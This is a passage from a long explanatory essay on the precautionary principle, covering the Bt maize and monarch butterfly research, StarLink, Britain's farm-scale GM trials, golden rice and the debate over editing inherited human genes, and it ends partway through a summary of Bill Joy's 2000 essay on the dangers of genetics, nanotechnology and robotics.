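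In May 1999, John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported a small laboratory test in *Nature*. They dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt pollen and others with pollen from ordinary maize, and left a third set clean. Each group had 25 caterpillars, five to a leaf. After four days, 56% of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen were alive, compared with all of those in the other two groups. The survivors weighed less than half as much as caterpillars from clean leaves.

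The experimenters judged by eye how much pollen to put on the leaves, aiming to match leaves from maize fields, and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. The ordinary pollen came from an unrelated hybrid, so the two kinds of pollen differed in more than the Bt gene. Losey and his colleagues asked for field data and a comparison with the risks of pesticides. Newspapers were less careful. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a 2022 review, lists the experiment among the publications that deepened mistrust of regulators.

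The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Asked To Limit Genetically Engineered Corn To Protect Butterflies* announced a petition to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict planting. The campaigners called the pollen "a prime example of genetic engineering gone awry". A second experiment seemed to support them. To address the complaint about artificial doses, Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000), in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, used milkweed on which Bt pollen had settled naturally in a maize field. After 48 hours, 20% of the caterpillars on these leaves had died, compared with 3% on leaves without pollen and none on leaves with ordinary pollen.

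When the EPA approved the crop, it knew that Bt proteins could kill butterflies. Nobody had measured how much pollen landed on milkweed, but the agency assumed that few butterflies would be exposed to much of the protein. It reasoned that exposure would be lower than in forests sprayed with Bt against gypsy moths, where researchers had found no widespread or irreversible harm.

### Toxicity multiplied by exposure

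In December 1999 the EPA ordered the companies selling Bt maize to supply the missing data. Its 2001 reassessment, the *Bt Plant-incorporated protectants Biopesticides Registration Action Document*, also describes a temporary precaution. Farmers already had to plant some non-Bt maize as a refuge, where pests could survive without evolving resistance. The EPA asked the companies to tell farmers to plant this refuge between the Bt maize and nearby prairies, woods or roadsides, as a buffer.

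The Agricultural Research Service, the US Department of Agriculture's research arm, and a consortium of biotechnology companies each put $100,000 into a grant pool. According to the service's *Q&A* on the project, the committee that chose the studies included a scientist from Monsanto and one from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The industry funding is a reason to treat the results with care, but a prominent critic also had a say in what the researchers studied.

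To estimate the risk, researchers needed to know how much the pollen harms a caterpillar and how much of it a caterpillar is likely to encounter. Very toxic pollen poses little risk if it rarely reaches caterpillars, but even mildly toxic pollen could matter if it covered most of the milkweed in the Midwest.

Field teams made about 5,000 measurements of pollen on milkweed leaves across the American maize-growing region. *A Screening Level Approach for Nontarget Insect Risk Assessment* (Wolt, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) gives the averages and compares them with the dose that killed half of newly hatched monarchs. For Event 176, the earliest commercial Bt maize, the lower of two estimates of that dose was 161 grains per square centimetre. For the other varieties, the Agricultural Research Service reports toxic effects only above 1,000 grains. The following ratios are the measured pollen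 density divided by these doses.

| Position of milkweed | Average pollen, grains per cm² | Relative to the dose of Event 176 that kills half | Relative to the 1,000-grain threshold for other varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the field | 171 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| At the edge | 63 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1 metre away | 35 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 2 metres away | 14 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4–5 metres away | 8 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

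The two columns of ratios use different measures of toxicity. One is the dose that kills half the animals, and the other is the dose below which researchers saw no toxic effect. The difference between Event 176 and the other varieties is still large. An average leaf in a field of Event 176 carried enough pollen to kill about half the young caterpillars eating it, and the Agricultural Research Service reports some harm from this variety at only 10 grains. An average leaf in a field of the other varieties carried about a sixth of the amount needed for any visible effect.

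This also explains the second alarming experiment, because Hansen Jesse and Obrycki had used pollen from Event 176. The Cornell result is harder to explain, as that pollen came from a variety that later proved far less toxic. It may have been contaminated with ground-up anthers, the parts of the flower that make the pollen, which contain much more of the protein. Researchers found that pollen samples could contain these fragments, and that the harm disappeared when they were sieved out. Young caterpillars in the field are too small to eat whole anthers.

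To extend results from single leaves to the whole monarch population, researchers had to multiply by three more fractions: the share of caterpillars on milkweed in or near maize, the share of those feeding during the week or two when maize sheds pollen, and the share of maize that was Bt. In *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001) put the Bt share at 19% for North America. After two years of work, they judged the effect of then-current commercial varieties on monarch populations "negligible".

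Their evidence mostly covered short exposures, and longer ones turned out to do some harm. In five studies, Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004) exposed caterpillars to natural pollen deposits for as long as the maize was shedding. About 24% fewer of them reached adulthood than of caterpillars exposed to ordinary pollen, and the survivors developed more slowly and weighed about 5% less. Across the Corn Belt, which holds half the breeding population, the researchers estimated only 0.6% additional mortality because few caterpillars would be exposed. That estimate corresponds to about one in 40 receiving the full exposure (0.025 × 0.24 = 0.006).

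The original suspicion was therefore right about one variety, Event 176, and mostly wrong about the rest. Regulators had approved Event 176 in 1995 after finding no threat to other wildlife. It never covered more than 2% of American maize land, and the EPA let its approvals expire in 2001. If it had been the market leader, the same multiplication would have given a much higher estimate of the risk to monarchs.

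The temporary buffer was a modest success as policy, because it cost little and the EPA withdrew it when better data arrived. But it failed to protect the butterflies. The fieldwork showed that many monarchs laid their eggs on milkweed inside the maize, where a strip at the edge could not help them. This case illustrates Turner and Hartzell's objection that choosing a good precaution requires knowing how the harm comes about.

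Wolt and colleagues, two of whom worked for the seed company Dow AgroSciences, examined whether regulators could have reached the right answer without all this fieldwork. They estimated the monarch's sensitivity from published tests on 11 other species. As a precaution, they chose a figure near the sensitive end of the range, but monarchs proved nine times more sensitive than that to the pure protein. Their estimate of pollen at the field edge was more than 30 times too high, which partly offset the first error, and the method still correctly placed the risk in the field and within about a metre of it. That is a useful result for a screening method, but it depended on the pollen estimate being too high.

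### StarLink and containment by rule

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis, for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. The EPA was concerned about its protein, Cry9C, which resisted digestion and heat, as many food allergens do. The Bt proteins in the other approved crops broke down in simulated stomach fluid within seven minutes, according to *Are Bt crops safe?*, an account by EPA staff (Mendelsohn, Kough and colleagues, 2003). Nobody had shown that Cry9C caused allergies, so the EPA was acting on a plausible sign of danger.

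The restriction depended on people separating two kinds of maize that looked the same. Growers had to leave a buffer of about 200 metres around the crop, because pollen could carry the gene into a neighbour's maize. They also had to send the harvest to feed or industrial buyers, and grain elevators had to keep the loads separate. Many farmers later said nobody had told them about the restriction.

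It failed within three seasons. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a commercial laboratory had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and recalls eventually covered about 300 products. Aventis stopped selling the seed and, with the Department of Agriculture, began buying up the harvest. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American maize land, but mixing in grain elevators and mills had spread traces much more widely, including into exports to Japan and South Korea.

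After the news broke, people reported allergic reactions to maize products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified 28 people whose symptoms were consistent with an allergic reaction. It collected blood from those who agreed, and the Food and Drug Administration tested the samples for antibodies to Cry9C. In June 2001 the CDC reported that it had found no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions. In a later blinded clinical test, one man who had reported a reaction ate StarLink maize and did not react.

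These results were reassuring but not conclusive. Nobody had a blood sample from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so the laboratory could not confirm that its test would detect such an allergy. The test also used protein made in bacteria instead of in maize. The EPA's scientific advisers had judged the protein moderately likely to be an allergen but thought people had eaten too little of it for allergies to be probable. In 2001 they concluded that the blood tests made allergies even less probable but did not rule them out.

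People ate StarLink maize despite the rule meant to keep it out of human food, so if it did no harm, that was because the dose was small or the protein was harmless. The rule placed its costs on farmers and grain handlers, who gained nothing from complying and could not see a violation. Neither the company nor the government routinely tested food for the protein. Cheap tests later made it possible for inspectors and mills to enforce the rule, and by 2008 regulators were satisfied that StarLink had almost disappeared from the food supply.

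The EPA cancelled StarLink's registration in February 2001 at Aventis's request. Mendelsohn and colleagues wrote that the EPA no longer expected to consider approving a crop for animal feed but not for human food. The agency had learned to approve a crop only if the consequences of someone breaking its conditions would be acceptable.

### The farm-scale trials in Britain

British regulators had the opposite difficulty, because they contained their trials too strictly to learn much from them. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who had shaped British GM policy. In it, Julie Hill, who had served on the government's advisory committee on releases, recalled that the committee had attached so many conditions to small trials that the results gave no idea of what would happen on commercial farms. She called this "incredibly precautionary",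 but only until someone had to decide about commercial growing.

The committee's former chair also said that no procedure existed for adding up the effects of separate decisions. If one insect-resistant crop covered a small share of the land, members could reasonably conclude that birds would lose little food. But if every farmer grew such crops, the chair said, the effect would be "enormous".

The Farm Scale Evaluations addressed the first of these problems. The government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially in Britain while ecologists studied them on working farms. Ministers had tied the EU halt to new labelling laws rather than to a research programme. Researchers published the results for beet, maize and spring oilseed rape in October 2003 and those for winter oilseed rape in 2005.

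All the GM varieties tolerated a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills most plants, so farmers could spray the whole field after the crop had come up without harming it. Conventional growers had to use more selective herbicides, often earlier in the season. The ecologists wanted to know whether this change in weed control would affect farmland wildlife, since weeds feed insects and their seeds feed birds.

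The ecologists used about 60 fields for each crop and split each field in two. They randomly assigned the GM variety to one half and the conventional variety to the other, and the farmer managed each half in the way normal for that crop. Both halves had the same soil, weather and surroundings, so differences between them were likely to come from the crop and its management. The ecologists had planned for enough fields to have a good chance of detecting a 50% difference.

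Matthew Heard and colleagues reported the results for weeds. In beet and spring rape, the GM halves had more weeds early on because farmers sprayed them later. After spraying, weeds in the GM halves ended up with between a third and a sixth of the mass of those in the conventional halves and dropped correspondingly fewer seeds. The stock of weed seeds in the soil was about 20% lower afterwards. In maize, by contrast, weeds in the GM halves had 82% more mass late in the season and dropped 87% more seeds.

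Insect numbers mostly rose and fell with weed numbers. Ecologists counted fewer butterflies in GM beet and spring rape, and fewer bees in GM beet. Springtails, tiny animals that live on decaying matter, were more common in all three GM crops, probably because the later spraying left more dead weeds for them to eat.

The herbicides explain this pattern much better than the inserted gene, which would have had to harm wildlife in two crops and help it in the third. Most of the conventional maize received atrazine or a related chemical, which kills weeds so persistently that the herbicide regime for GM maize was mild by comparison. European regulators were withdrawing atrazine just as the results appeared, so the comparison risked becoming out of date. But Joe Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2004 and found that without such chemicals the advantage of GM maize would shrink by about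 a third. A conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop, sprayed in the same way, should have had much the same effect as its GM equivalent.

Each field in the trials grew the test crop for only one season, so the results could not show how decades of such farming would affect birds or resolve the former chair's worry about cumulative effects. The trials also tested only one pattern of spraying. A farmer who sprayed later, or left strips unsprayed, could have kept more weeds with the same GM seed.

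Even so, the trials changed government decisions. In March 2004 the government accepted the maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the beet and the rape under the management used in the trials. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic, and no farmer grew it commercially. The trials had produced good evidence, but they took several years and cost Britain roughly £6 million.

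### Present evidence on safety and ecology

The best-known general review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee found no substantiated evidence that eating the GM crops then on sale was riskier than eating conventional ones. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them, and found no pattern suggesting harm from GM food. National trends would not reveal a small or rare effect, but animal feeding studies and chemical analyses of the food also supported the committee's finding. The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it described the evolution of resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers.

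Insects have also evolved resistance. By 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues had counted 26 cases of resistance that made a Bt crop noticeably less effective in the field. American regulators had foreseen this and required the refuges, generally 20% of the maize area in the Corn Belt and 50% in cotton-growing areas. Pests have remained susceptible for decades in some places but became resistant within a few years in others, partly because there was too little refuge. Like the StarLink rule, refuges depend on farmers accepting a burden for other people's benefit.

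European regulators still restrict Bt maize on the basis of the monarch research. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* covers MON 810, a Bt maize grown in Spain. EFSA's models suggest that its pollen could endanger nearby species of butterfly and moth with very high or extreme sensitivity to the Bt protein. EFSA knows of no such species and calls the risk "largely hypothetical", but it still recommends leaving 20 metres between the maize and protected habitats where susceptible species may live. The monitoring report contained no information on whether anyone was keeping that distance.

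EFSA's *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report* explains that the risk remains hypothetical because hardly anyone has tested species that are not pests. That lack of testing is a good reason for caution, since an estimate made before 2001 from tests on pests understated the monarch's sensitivity by a factor of nine. A 20-metre gap is also a small burden, and most of the pollen falls well within it.

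Monarchs did become much rarer, but the timing makes Bt pollen an unlikely main cause. The US Geological Survey's *Non-Negligible Near-Term Risk of Extinction to the Eastern Migratory Population* (2023) dates the start of the decline to the mid-1970s, some 20 years before Bt maize. *Monarch Conservation Planning Tools* (Rohweder and Thogmartin, 2016) names the loss of the Mexican forests where the butterflies winter and the loss of milkweed to herbicides as the two main causes. Herbicide-tolerant crops worsened the loss of milkweed because they let farmers kill the plants growing among their maize and soya. But these crops cannot have started the decline, and the 2023 study finds that it seemed to stop in the early 2000s, while their use was still growing.

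The evidence that GM crops reduce monarch numbers is stronger for herbicide spraying than for the pollen toxin publicly debated in 1999. The British trials had also linked effects on wildlife to herbicide use. An assessment of the new protein alone would miss these effects, and a rule covering only GM plants would miss them in herbicide-tolerant crops produced by conventional breeding.

### Golden rice and the price of waiting

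One interpretation of this record is that precaution produced useful knowledge. Pressure over the monarch led to a large body of data in two years, at modest cost and without taking Bt maize off the market, and it hastened scrutiny of the one dangerous variety. The British pause revealed an effect that ordinary approval would probably have missed. The other interpretation is that most of the feared harms proved small or absent, and people who could have benefited had to wait. European farmers and consumers lost little by waiting for herbicide-tolerant beet, so supporting the second interpretation requires a case in which the benefit was large.

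The usual example is golden rice, which Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced in January 2000. They had engineered the rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, especially where families eat little besides rice. The developers intended to give the seed to poor farmers without charging for the technology.

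Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated in 2006 that golden rice could reduce the health burden of vitamin A deficiency in India by between 9% and 59%, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used the beta-carotene. In their optimistic scenario, it would save nearly 40,000 lives a year. In 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because the rice was not in use. They also calculated that a government weighing costs and benefits would have had to perceive costs of at least $199 million a year to justify waiting.

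The dollar figure is an estimate, inferred from the delay, of how strong the fear or political pressure would have to be to explain it. It is not a measured loss. The life-years figure does estimate harm, but it depends on two assumptions, that a useful rice was ready in the early 2000s and that opposition kept it from people.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed that assumption. The first golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a far richer version appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow. They eventually dropped their leading candidate for another version after it yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Critics add that other measures were working in the meantime. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from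 about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without golden rice.

Potrykus blamed regulation more than protesters. Regulators approve each insertion of a gene separately and require expensive data on each, which pushes a public project to commit early to one candidate. If that candidate disappoints, years of work are lost. If he was right, precaution also caused some of the technical delay, although nobody has shown how much.

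The causes of the later delays are easier to identify. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had accepted the rice as safe to eat by 2018. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, and farmers began to plant it. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views about the rice's risks. Under Philippine court rules, judges must apply the precautionary principle in environmental cases where the science is uncertain. In Bangladesh, a 2017 application was still undecided in April 2024.

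So the second reading is right about golden rice since about 2017. By then a usable variety existed and food regulators were satisfied, but children who might have eaten it were still short of vitamin A. The reading is too strong for the 2000s. The years of waiting in Bangladesh and the Philippine ruling also differ from the monarch research and the British trials in a way that matters for judging precaution, because no one was given the task of producing the evidence that would end the wait.

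## Changing inherited human genes: the arguments for waiting

The delay to golden rice harmed an identifiable group, children short of vitamin A. Far fewer people stood to gain from changing inherited human genes, and around 2000 most governments and scientists agreed that nobody should attempt it yet. Some were waiting for evidence that the technique was safe, while others would have objected even with that evidence.

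### Treating a patient and changing descendants

Somatic gene therapy alters a patient's body cells, while germline modification alters eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, or an early embryo. A growing embryo copies the change into all its tissues, including its own future eggs or sperm.

An embryo cannot refuse germline modification, whereas adult patients can refuse somatic therapy if they think the risk is too high. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, pointed out that correcting a person's germ cells does not treat that person's own disease. The benefit goes to a future child, and parents often have other ways to have a healthy child.

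### The UCLA symposium

On 20 March 1998 about a thousand people attended a public meeting on germline engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. The organisers, Gregory Stock and John Campbell, had invited mostly supporters, among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Stock's account in Telepolis, *The Prospects for Human Germline Engineering*, reports general agreement that people would alter the human germline and that only the method and date were in doubt. The necessary discoveries would come from fertility clinics, animal research and ordinary gene therapy, even if no one set out to make them.

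Stock and Campbell proposed adding an artificial chromosome that carried new genes rather than repairing existing ones, which they thought less likely to disturb the rest of the genome. They also tried to answer ethical objections through the design. The added genes could stay inactive until the recipient, as an adult, chose to take a drug that switched them on, which would allow a form of consent. Another switch could stop the chromosome from passing to the next generation. Stock asked the audience whether they would accept a safe chromosome that gave their child an extra decade or two of life, and about two-thirds said yes.

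Afterwards Stock recommended that the United States resist international efforts to block germline research and that it let federal reviewers consider proposals, according to *Engineering the Human Germline*, an account by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the technology. Stock argued that nobody could regulate wisely before the dangers became concrete, but also expected responsible doctors to wait until the method was safe and reliable. On physical safety, Stock was therefore closer to the advocates of a moratorium than the rhetoric suggested, and differed from them mainly in trusting doctors and existing regulators to enforce the wait.

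### Article 13 and the AAAS report

European governments had already prohibited such changes by treaty. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine opened for signature at Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997 and took effect in December 1999. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Researchers may still alter eggs and sperm in the laboratory, with approval, if nobody uses them to start a pregnancy. The prohibition is a ban rather than a moratorium because the article has no expiry date and doesn't specify what evidence would end it.

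In September 2000 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the largest general scientific society in the United States, published a report by Mark Frankel and Audrey Chapman. They had worked with a panel of scientists, ethicists, theologians and lawyers, and concluded that nobody could yet modify inherited human genes safely or responsibly. Before any human trial, they wanted a public body to oversee both publicly and privately funded work, and a broad public discussion of which uses were acceptable.

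Their safety test depended on the method. If scientists added foreign DNA, they would have to identify the exact change and study its effects over several generations, to catch damage that developed slowly. If they only corrected a faulty gene, they would have to sequence the whole genome and show that nothing else had changed. They would probably not need the multigenerational study, because the correction would restore a normal sequence. Nobody could meet either standard in 2000, but a laboratory could eventually do the work each required.

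Frankel and Chapman also wanted to stop procedures that changed inherited genes by accident. Progress Educational Trust's *Call for ban on germline gene therapy* describes their example, a fertility treatment in which doctors injected material from a donor's egg into the patient's egg and could transfer a little of the donor's DNA with it. By contrast, the Council of Europe's commentary on Article 13 exempts cancer treatments that damage a patient's eggs or sperm as a side effect, because the article concerns deliberate changes. A rule meant only to protect descendants from physical harm would have little reason to treat deliberate and accidental changes differently.

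The report had critics in the industry. Gene therapy was under scrutiny for a patient's death in a 1999 trial when BioCentury's *Scare tactics* accused the AAAS of implying that the technology was out of control. *Scare tactics* still called the report's recommendations "generally reasonable".

### Equality, human nature and the case against restriction

Two widely read American books moved the argument away from safety. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama based human rights on a shared human nature, meaning the typical human traits that come more from genes than from upbringing. He feared that if rich parents bought genetic advantages for their children, people would lose their grounds for regarding one another as equals. He wanted regulators with legal powers to permit treatment and restrict enhancement, meaning the improvement of healthy people.

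In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben accepted somatic therapy but rejected germline engineering altogether. He argued that engineered children could never be sure their talents and efforts were their own. He also thought parents would feel forced to buy improvements because other parents were buying them, and that each child would be outdated once newer improvements appeared.

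Stock had made nearly the same prediction about obsolete children and found it reassuring. He expected that people with a twenty-year-old artificial chromosome would want the latest version for their children, so few would want to pass theirs on. On inequality, Stock compared genetic improvements to televisions, which began as luxuries and became cheap. Prices may fall that way, but this does not answer Fukuyama, because an improvement made to embryos cannot help a child born before the price falls.

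The British philosopher John Harris defended enhancement on principle. Parents already try to improve their children's health and abilities through vaccination and schooling, and Harris saw no moral reason to treat a genetic method differently if it was equally safe. He also argued that lack of consent cannot by itself rule out germline changes, because future people cannot consent to any of the decisions that determine the world and genes they inherit. Parents and doctors would still have the ordinary duty not to expose a child to needless danger.

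### What the precautionary principle can justify

The precautionary principle applies well to physical harm. In *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) identify three ways an edit could hurt a child and later descendants. It could change DNA in the wrong place, the intended change could have unforeseen effects, or a variant that protects against one disease could raise the risk of another.

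Koplin and colleagues propose a version of the principle based on a sufficient level of well-being. Suppose well-being runs from 0, which is death, to 100, and a decent life begins at 80. An edit has a 99% chance of bringing a child to 100 and a 1% chance of killing the child. Its expected value is 99 (0.99 × 100), so a cost-benefit analysis would recommend it for a child who would otherwise be at 95. Koplin and colleagues would reject it because that child would have a decent life without it. They would accept the same odds for a child who would otherwise be at 50. They argue that no plausible version of the principle rules out all germline editing.

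The example compares an edited child with the same child unedited. Parents who can choose a healthy embryo have a better option than either, so the argument supports editing only when they cannot. Koplin and colleagues also argue that not editing has risks, since modern medicine may let harmful mutations accumulate in the population. Any such accumulation would take many generations, so it is a reason to avoid a permanent ban but not much reason to start editing soon.

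Evidence can settle much of the dispute about physical harm once people agree on a standard. Stock used natural conception as the standard and said that about 75% of naturally fertilised embryos never reach term. Schleidgen and colleagues (2020), in *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas*, consider a case in which editing adds no more risk than the mutation rate of established fertility treatments. Researchers could test an editing method against either standard, first in animals and then in embryos that will not be implanted. Some uncertainty would remain, because an effect might appear only in old age or in a grandchild.

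The feared harm to human nature does not fit the principle. In Neil Manson's scheme, it fails the damage condition, so the question of evidence does not arise. McKibben and Stock expected similar behaviour from parents but disagreed about whether it was bad, so observing the behaviour could not settle their dispute. The AAAS panel could not agree on the harm either. *A germ of an idea leads to GM people*, in Times Higher Education, quotes Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian on the panel, as saying, "We just could not see how germline modification affected human dignity."

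Inequality is an intermediate case. Researchers could measure who buys genetic improvements and how much those improvements help, and a government could act on early signs of a widening gap. But the remedy might be to pay for everyone's access, or to restrict enhancement while allowing treatment. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* (2025) extends the principle to social harms, and favours reducing risks and finding alternatives that preserve essential benefits. The principle can therefore justify monitoring and temporary limits in response to inequality, but it does not determine how much inequality a society should accept.

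Some defenders of the European ban explicitly want to keep it even after the technology becomes safe and effective. The Austrian politician Stefan Schennach argued for this in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. A ban kept on those terms is a moral prohibition. People may have good reasons for it, but they have to defend those reasons directly, because uncertainty about harm would no longer support the ban.

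### The edited twins

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place with an enzyme, to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The embryos were healthy, so the experiment exposed the twins to risk for little medical benefit. His own data showed edits that did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and signs that not every cell carried the same change.

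Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. A Chinese court convicted He of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In March 2019 a group that included two pioneers of CRISPR called for a global moratorium on clinical use. The organisers of the summit where He had spoken also called the work irresponsible, but they wanted scientists to define a "translational pathway", a set of standards leading to clinical trials. Schennach objected that such a pathway replaced the question of whether to edit with the question of how.

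Governments mostly kept their restrictions. In a 2020 survey cited by Schennach, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none explicitly permitted them. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) left the article's wording unchanged. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials involving such pregnancies.

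### The ten-year moratorium call and the new companies

On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on changing inherited human genes. They were the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: the method was unsafe, there was no compelling medical need for it, and the world lacked both ethical agreement and adequate regulation. They proposed stronger legal prohibitions, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials.

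A ten-year moratorium has a fixed length, whereas the AAAS had set conditions. A fixed date is easy to understand and avoids arguments about whether the evidence is good enough yet. But safety data could arrive in six years or in twenty, and for that reason the European Commission's guidelines of 2000 make the length of a precautionary measure depend on the progress of research. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, partly address this problem by asking for a halt until legal frameworks exist and society reaches a consensus, but the second condition is so demanding that it could make the moratorium permanent.

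The signatories also had an interest in the outcome, because many of their members develop somatic therapies. They warned that a premature attempt at germline editing could damage trust in the whole field. That interest doesn't make their safety argument wrong, but it helps explain why an industry lobby asked for a halt.

By then investors were backing companies that wanted to edit embryos. Preventive, co-founded by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Business Standard (2025) reports that the company promised not to run human trials until it had established safety, and was looking at places such as the United Arab Emirates because of the American ban. One competitor, Bootstrap Bio, stopped work in late 2025, and another, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder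 conflict", according to Undark (2026). *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its methods on cells in September 2026.

The technical case for waiting has weakened somewhat. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University made precise changes in human embryos with base editing, which alters single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that the scientists avoided the chromosome damage that ordinary CRISPR causes. This removes one known danger, but it does not show that an edited embryo would become a healthy adult. Somatic treatment, which does not involve editing an embryo, has also advanced. In 2025 doctors used a customised base editor to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder.

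### Why the restraint lasted

For most of the period, nobody had a method good enough to use. Speakers at the 1998 symposium expected no clinical trials for at least one or two decades, and *Human Germline Genetic Modification* (Baruch, Huang and colleagues, 2005) reported that germline modification was still untried in humans. Restraint became a real choice only after 2012, when CRISPR made editing cheap and fairly precise. Within six years, He Jiankui had edited human embryos that were carried to birth.

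The best explanation for its survival since then is that few couples need editing. Clinics can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant one without the disease. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, so the chance that all of six embryos are affected is one in 4,096. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, that chance is one in 64. It rises to one in eight with only three embryos, so selection fails some couples. Selection always fails when a parent has two copies of a dominant disease gene, as a few people with Huntington's disease do, because every embryo inherits one.

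Parents who chose editing would still need the testing, because clinics would have to check whether each edit had worked. Even Stock, the technology's leading promoter, conceded in the article on the symposium that correcting a gene "simply cannot compete" with embryo selection.

In 2015 the British Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, in which a child receives a small amount of DNA from a donor's egg and a daughter can pass it on. Parliament kept the ban on implanting embryos with edited nuclear genes. Some women with mitochondrial disease have no healthy embryos to select, and they and their doctors had campaigned for the change. Mitochondrial donation was also easier to accept because it replaces DNA instead of rewriting it. Still, the patients for whom Parliament relaxed its rule on inherited changes lacked an alternative, whereas most of those who might use nuclear gene editing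 had one.

Law had an effect of its own. In 2001 American regulators told clinics that they needed permission for the egg treatment that had worried the AAAS, and the clinics stopped offering it, although infertile couples wanted it. Preventive's interest in the Emirates suggests that national bans also limit at least where funded companies work. Professional disapproval alone looks weaker. It did not stop He, who worked largely in secret, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not raise the alarm publicly.

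If people have refrained from editing inherited genes mainly because they don't need to, their restraint depends on what they want editing to do. Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of the parents' own genes, so it cannot provide the added years of life that two-thirds of Stock's audience said they would accept for a child. A safe method of making many changes at once would create demand that selection cannot meet and put far more pressure on the legal bans than they have faced so far.

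## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, an American computer scientist who was co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might drive humanity to extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of all three. Most people lost little when scientists left inherited human genes alone, but Joy's proposal would restrict technologies that investors and patients badly wanted.

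Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would merge with robots. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a passage about people depending on intelligent machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the passage, although its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, but in the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that molecular electronics, circuits made from single molecules, had become practical.

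People far outside the computer industry read the essay. According to Beliefnet's *Bill Joy Killjoy* (2000), it immediately got the attention of The New York Times. The columnist took many of Joy's fears seriously but was most sceptical about extinction or enslavement by robots.

### The argument in six steps

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one escaped organism or machine can become many.
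2. Knowledge alone is enough to misuse them. Builders of nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so small groups or individuals could cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments developed most weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories. Each commercial step looks sensible by itself, and together they add up to great power and great danger.
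4. A single accident or attack could destroy humanity or the living world, so people cannot afford to learn by making mistakes.
5. Defences would be as dangerous as the threat. K. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of molecular machines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might turn on the living world itself. He also rejected escape into space, because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow the rest.
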